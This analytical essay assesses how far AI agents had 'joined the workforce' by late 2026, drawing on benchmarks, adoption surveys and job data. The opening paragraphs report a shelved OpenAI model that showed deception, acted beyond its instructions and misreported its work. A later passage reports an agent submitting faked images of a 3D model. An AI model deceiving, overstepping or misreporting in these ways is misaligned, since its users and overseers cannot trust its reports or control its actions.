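Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to accurately report what it had done.

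These faults are especially serious in an agent that works alone, because the longer it works unsupervised, the more its user depends on the agent's own report of what it did. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The 2025 framework has no High or Critical threshold for deception or for exceeding instructions. It covers deception mainly as a research category and as something that could weaken the case for a model's safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July despite finding milder-sounding versions of both faults. Either GPT-6.1 Astra was considerably worse or OpenAI had raised its standards after the summer. With GPT-6 Astra, it had at least introduced an alignment test that could block a model even from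 internal use.

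## The claim that agents would join the workforce

A little over two weeks before OpenAI released Operator, Sam Altman published *Reflections*, a blog post about the company's history and plans. Altman (2025) wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that these agents might "materially change the output of companies".

Altman worded the claim cautiously. He wrote "may" and "first", so a few agents doing useful work at a few companies would have made the first half true. He also put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, which suggests that he didn't mean it quite literally. The second half, about companies' output, is harder to satisfy, because a company can use an agent every day and still produce no more than before.

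The prediction has three testable parts: agents can do work that people get paid for, companies use them to do it, and companies' output changes as a result. By December 2026 the evidence was good for the first part, mixed for the second and weak for the third. On all three, it was much stronger for programming than for other work.

### From forecast to sales pitch

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, soon gave a bolder version of the claim, without Altman's "may". He said in an interview that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, quotes the interview as an elaboration of Altman's claim.

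In a post called *Three Observations* on 9 February, Altman asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does at a top company, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would have no big new ideas, need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He called it a "real-but-relatively-junior virtual coworker" and asked readers to imagine a million of them, and then similar agents in every field of knowledge work.

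That post gives no date for any of this. Altman wrote that agents would "eventually" feel like co-workers and that people would mostly spend 2025 the way they had spent 2024. This forecast for the year is more modest than the one in *Reflections*, although companies could in principle change before most people noticed.

In June, at a conference run by the data company Snowflake, Altman compared agents at the time to an intern who could work for a couple of hours. A week later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) treated the first part of his prediction as settled, writing that 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". His only example was computer code, and he made no claim about companies' output. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights. That forecast has held up well. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, solved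 two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI used the language of employment more freely when it marketed ChatGPT agent in July. *OpenAI Pushes Deeper Into Business Software With New Agent*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported that the company pitched the agent for time-consuming "night work" such as financial analysis, research briefs and slide decks, and called it particularly effective at entry-level financial analysis. In its launch post, OpenAI promised that the agent would handle complex tasks "from start to finish".

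Altman was much more cautious that same day, writing on X that he would describe the product to his family as cutting edge and experimental, and that he wouldn't yet use it for high-stakes tasks or give it a lot of personal information. A bank's overnight financial analysis is usually both high-stakes and confidential, so a customer who followed his advice couldn't have used the product for some of the work OpenAI was advertising.

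In October 2025 OpenAI set targets of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman said the company might completely fail. These dated targets are easier to check than a prediction that something "may" happen, but OpenAI did not publish a test for what would count as an intern.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, just in time for the first target. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it the automated research intern he had wanted, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further, announcing that artificial general intelligence had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Pachocki may be right, since he is in a good position to know what his researchers hand over to the model. But outsiders need other evidence, because OpenAI in effect both set the target and decided that it had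 met it.

### Two tests of paid work

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its main evidence that the agent could do professional work was an internal test. Experts from a range of occupations supplied the tasks, such as preparing a competitive analysis of urgent care providers, building detailed amortisation schedules (which show how a borrower pays off a loan), and identifying usable water wells for a green hydrogen plant. Top performers in each field did the same tasks, and experts compared the agent's work with theirs. OpenAI reported that the agent's work was as good or better in roughly half the cases, across tasks of varying length.

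A second internal test covered the financial modelling that investment banks give to analysts in their first three years, such as modelling a company's accounts or a debt-funded buyout. OpenAI graded each task on hundreds of criteria. It reported that ChatGPT agent did significantly better than deep research and o3, but did not say how the agent compared with human analysts.

Three months later, *Remote Labor Index* reported that ChatGPT agent succeeded on only 1.3% of its freelance projects. Manus, the best agent in the study, succeeded on 2.5%.

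Mazeika and colleagues had three people compare each result with the client's brief and the freelancer's own work, and the majority decided whether the agent had passed. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, so differences in taste don't explain the low scores.

Both tests compared the agent with a skilled person, so a stricter standard probably doesn't explain much of the difference between 50% and 1.3%. Better models don't explain it either, because models of nearly the same generation show a similar gap. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of the same general kind as its internal one, with tasks from 44 occupations. In blind comparisons on 220 tasks, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time, with GPT-5 a close second, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). A month later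 GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

The most important difference is the type of work. OpenAI's tasks mostly ended in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a language model can produce largely by writing text and code. The freelance projects included architecture, animation, product design and video games. They took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, although half cost $200 or less. Mazeika and colleagues argued that earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing, fields in which models were already fairly good but that make up a small part of the freelance market.

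An agent also has more chances to fail on a whole project than on a single part. If it got each part of a six-part project right half the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶). It could look impressive on any single part and still almost never complete a project well enough for a client to pay for it.

The agents' failures fit this explanation. In a review of about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. Some had more than one problem. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and drawings of a house that changed appearance from one angle to the next. The agents often couldn't look at their own work closely enough to notice such errors. They did best with sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive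 charts.

Neither test closely resembles a normal job. OpenAI acknowledged that each GDPval task was a single attempt, with no chance to build up context or improve a draft after feedback. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. It also left out back-end programming, which is work on the parts of software that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the study's website. Leaving out this work probably lowered the scores, since agents were best at programming.

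ChatGPT agent's 1.3% and OpenAI's 50% are therefore poor estimates of, respectively, how useful the agent was in an office and how much of a job it could take over. The first claim in *Reflections* was true in 2025 only if "work" means well-defined tasks that somebody checks afterwards.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

Agents have improved enormously on the Remote Labor Index since then.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed | OpenAI's best result |
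|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | GPT-5: 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | GPT-5.5: 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |

Most of the increase came in the second half of the period. The Decoder reported that the record before July 2026 was 4.17%, held by Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Cowork software. The November scores come from Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singled out this result among the model's many benchmarks and thought it alone showed that Fable 5.2 could do previously impossible tasks.

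Better software around the models also helped. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, describes the July results. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives more details of the set-up. One agent did the work and a second, the critic, acted as a demanding client, opening the files, taking screenshots and checking them against the brief. The critic sent faulty work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. It could catch the sort of mistake that had made agents fail in 2025, such as an empty file or a video that was far too short.

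Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models, because its price per word was higher. If every project had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $930 ($150 divided by 0.161), more than the $633 the average freelancer charged. With the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, the cost would fall to about $360. The real costs were probably lower, since $150 was a limit, but an employer would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

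Fable 5's July score covers only the 218 of 240 projects it had attempted when American export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6% and still come first.

People still need to check agents' work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead, they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the file and inspecting the model's shape. A company that let one agent approve another's work could greatly overestimate how good that work is.

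Checking the work is much quicker than doing it. In the original study, an evaluator needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge whether an agent had completed a project. Evaluators could compare the agent's work with a finished human version, which a real client would not have, but even an hour of checking is short compared with a project that takes a freelancer a day or more. An agent could therefore be worth trying even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

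The two kinds of test still give different results in late 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,800 and Fable 5.2 scored 1,785 on AA-Briefcase, which ranks models by comparing their office work head to head. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 completed only about half as many projects as Fable 5.2. A model can apparently be as good as its rival at writing a briefing but much worse at finishing a long, varied project.

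### Programming

In February 2025, Altman singled out the software engineer as an especially important case, and his forecast has been most accurate for programming. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by January 2026 he was telling developers that an engineer's job was moving from writing code by hand to directing models that write it. By July, Codex had about eight million weekly users, more than any of OpenAI's other agents from 2025 ever had.

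FrontierCode 2.0 comes fairly close to testing whether an agent can do a programmer's job. It checks whether an agent's change to a real open-source project is good enough for the project to accept, not only whether it passes tests. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 49.1% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 42.8%. On FrontierSWE v2, another programming test, they scored 69.9% and 65.5%.

The prices are low compared with a programmer's wages. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at its "high" setting, according to Franzen. At its maximum setting, the model cost an average of $44.70 per task but scored lower than at the setting just below.

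Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra on its own projects before the release and concluded that the model was a fully capable AI engineer. Astra could train models, label data, find faults in its own runs and restart them, which the newsletter described as the work of a junior engineer. The newsletter estimated the cost of one agent at about $6 an hour, because Astra wrote 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens. On that basis, Astra cost $100 over two days for a job that might cost $200 to $1,000 a day with a person.

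That comparison is a little too favorable to the agent. The hourly figure leaves out the cost of the text the model reads and of the time people spend checking its work. Astra also often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which quickly raises the cost. OpenAI had given the newsletter early access and generous limits. Still, the description closely matches the junior coworker Altman had imagined nineteen months earlier, including the many copies working together.

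There is also some evidence that software companies get more done with agents. An engineer at Vercel, which makes tools for building websites, told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had finished projects in a few days that his team had spent weeks on with other models. Anthropic chose that testimonial for its own launch, so it shows that such results are possible but not that they are typical. Franzen suggested that companies measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

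Most office work lacks the automatic tests and established practice of review that programming has, so agents' success in programming is weak evidence that they will soon do as well in marketing or human resources.

### Use, profits and jobs

Outside programming, many people use AI at work but few depend on it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was over 60%.

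These surveys count the use of any kind of AI, so someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as a user. The share of employees who hand whole tasks to an agent must be smaller. ChatGPT agent did little to increase that share, because most of its users stopped using it within months.

OpenAI offers its own accounting department as an example of an agent doing a regular job. The department built an agent that prepares much of the monthly close of its books. It drafts journal entries, checks that balances match, and analyses differences from one period to the next. OpenAI says this takes minutes and that the agent also produces the documents an accountant needs to review the result. The agent has a recurring task inside a company, which is close to what Altman described in 2025. However, OpenAI sells the product and does not say how many hours its accountants save or how many errors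 they find.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. Altman had written about a material change in output, a higher bar than "any effect", so the share of companies that would meet it is probably well below 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure of output, since a company could produce more and pass the benefit to customers through lower prices. But if agents had already changed what most companies produce, more companies would presumably have reported an effect on profit.

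Job losses are an even less reliable guide. TechRadar (2026), citing the tracking site Layoffs.fyi, reported that 252 companies had announced cuts affecting 124,255 employees so far that year. That count includes cuts made for any reason. Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying in March that almost every company making layoffs blamed AI "whether or not it really is about AI". A company that has hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient.

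In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study employment among people aged 22 to 25. They found that it had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed work. The decline began in late 2022, more than two years before Operator, so agents can't have started it. Chatbots or other changes in the technology industry at the time may have done so.

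At a conference in Sydney in May 2026, Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He thought OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, TechRadar reported.

Altman gave a personal reason for changing his mind. He had let AI answer his email and Slack messages, sometimes without approving the replies first, and then realised how much he valued dealing with people himself. In *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, Small pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, when sounding reassuring about jobs would have been useful. But Altman was also admitting that his product had changed the economy less than he had predicted, which wouldn't obviously attract investors.

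### The sceptics and what has happened since

Exactly a year after Altman made the prediction, Newport asked why it had failed. On the evidence available then, Newport was mostly right that it had. The best agent could complete one in forty freelance projects, ChatGPT agent had lost most of its users, and the errands Weil had promised still needed a person nearby to log in and approve things. Programming was a large exception. If the prediction required only a few useful agents at a few companies, Codex and its competitors fulfilled it in 2025.

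In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had compared Operator to a humanoid robot, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He used coding agents and was impressed by them, but he didn't think anyone could employ one as they would an intern. He thought agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well enough, and couldn't learn on the job because they forgot what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve.

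Several of these shortcomings have shrunk much faster than that. OpenAI's models passed the human score on the original kind of OSWorld task within five months of the interview. OpenAI's dots now remember what they learn about a user between conversations, although keeping notes is much less than learning a profession. Eleven months after Karpathy said that agents couldn't do an intern's job, Pachocki said that OpenAI had an agent that could.

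Karpathy's timetable now looks too slow for individual abilities, but his comparison with an employee still holds up. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examined the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expected agents with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but argued that even very high scores would not mean that agents could take over a whole profession, because the tasks in all three tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone still has to decide what needs doing, find out what the client wants, and gather the files that agents are given at the start of a test.

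In November 2026 Epoch AI, where Brand and Burnham published their analysis, gave six of the newest models real tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch's general index of AI ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is one small research organisation with demanding standards, and a model that falls short of them may still save its staff a lot of time. But its employees know their own work well, so they could judge the results by whether they would use them.
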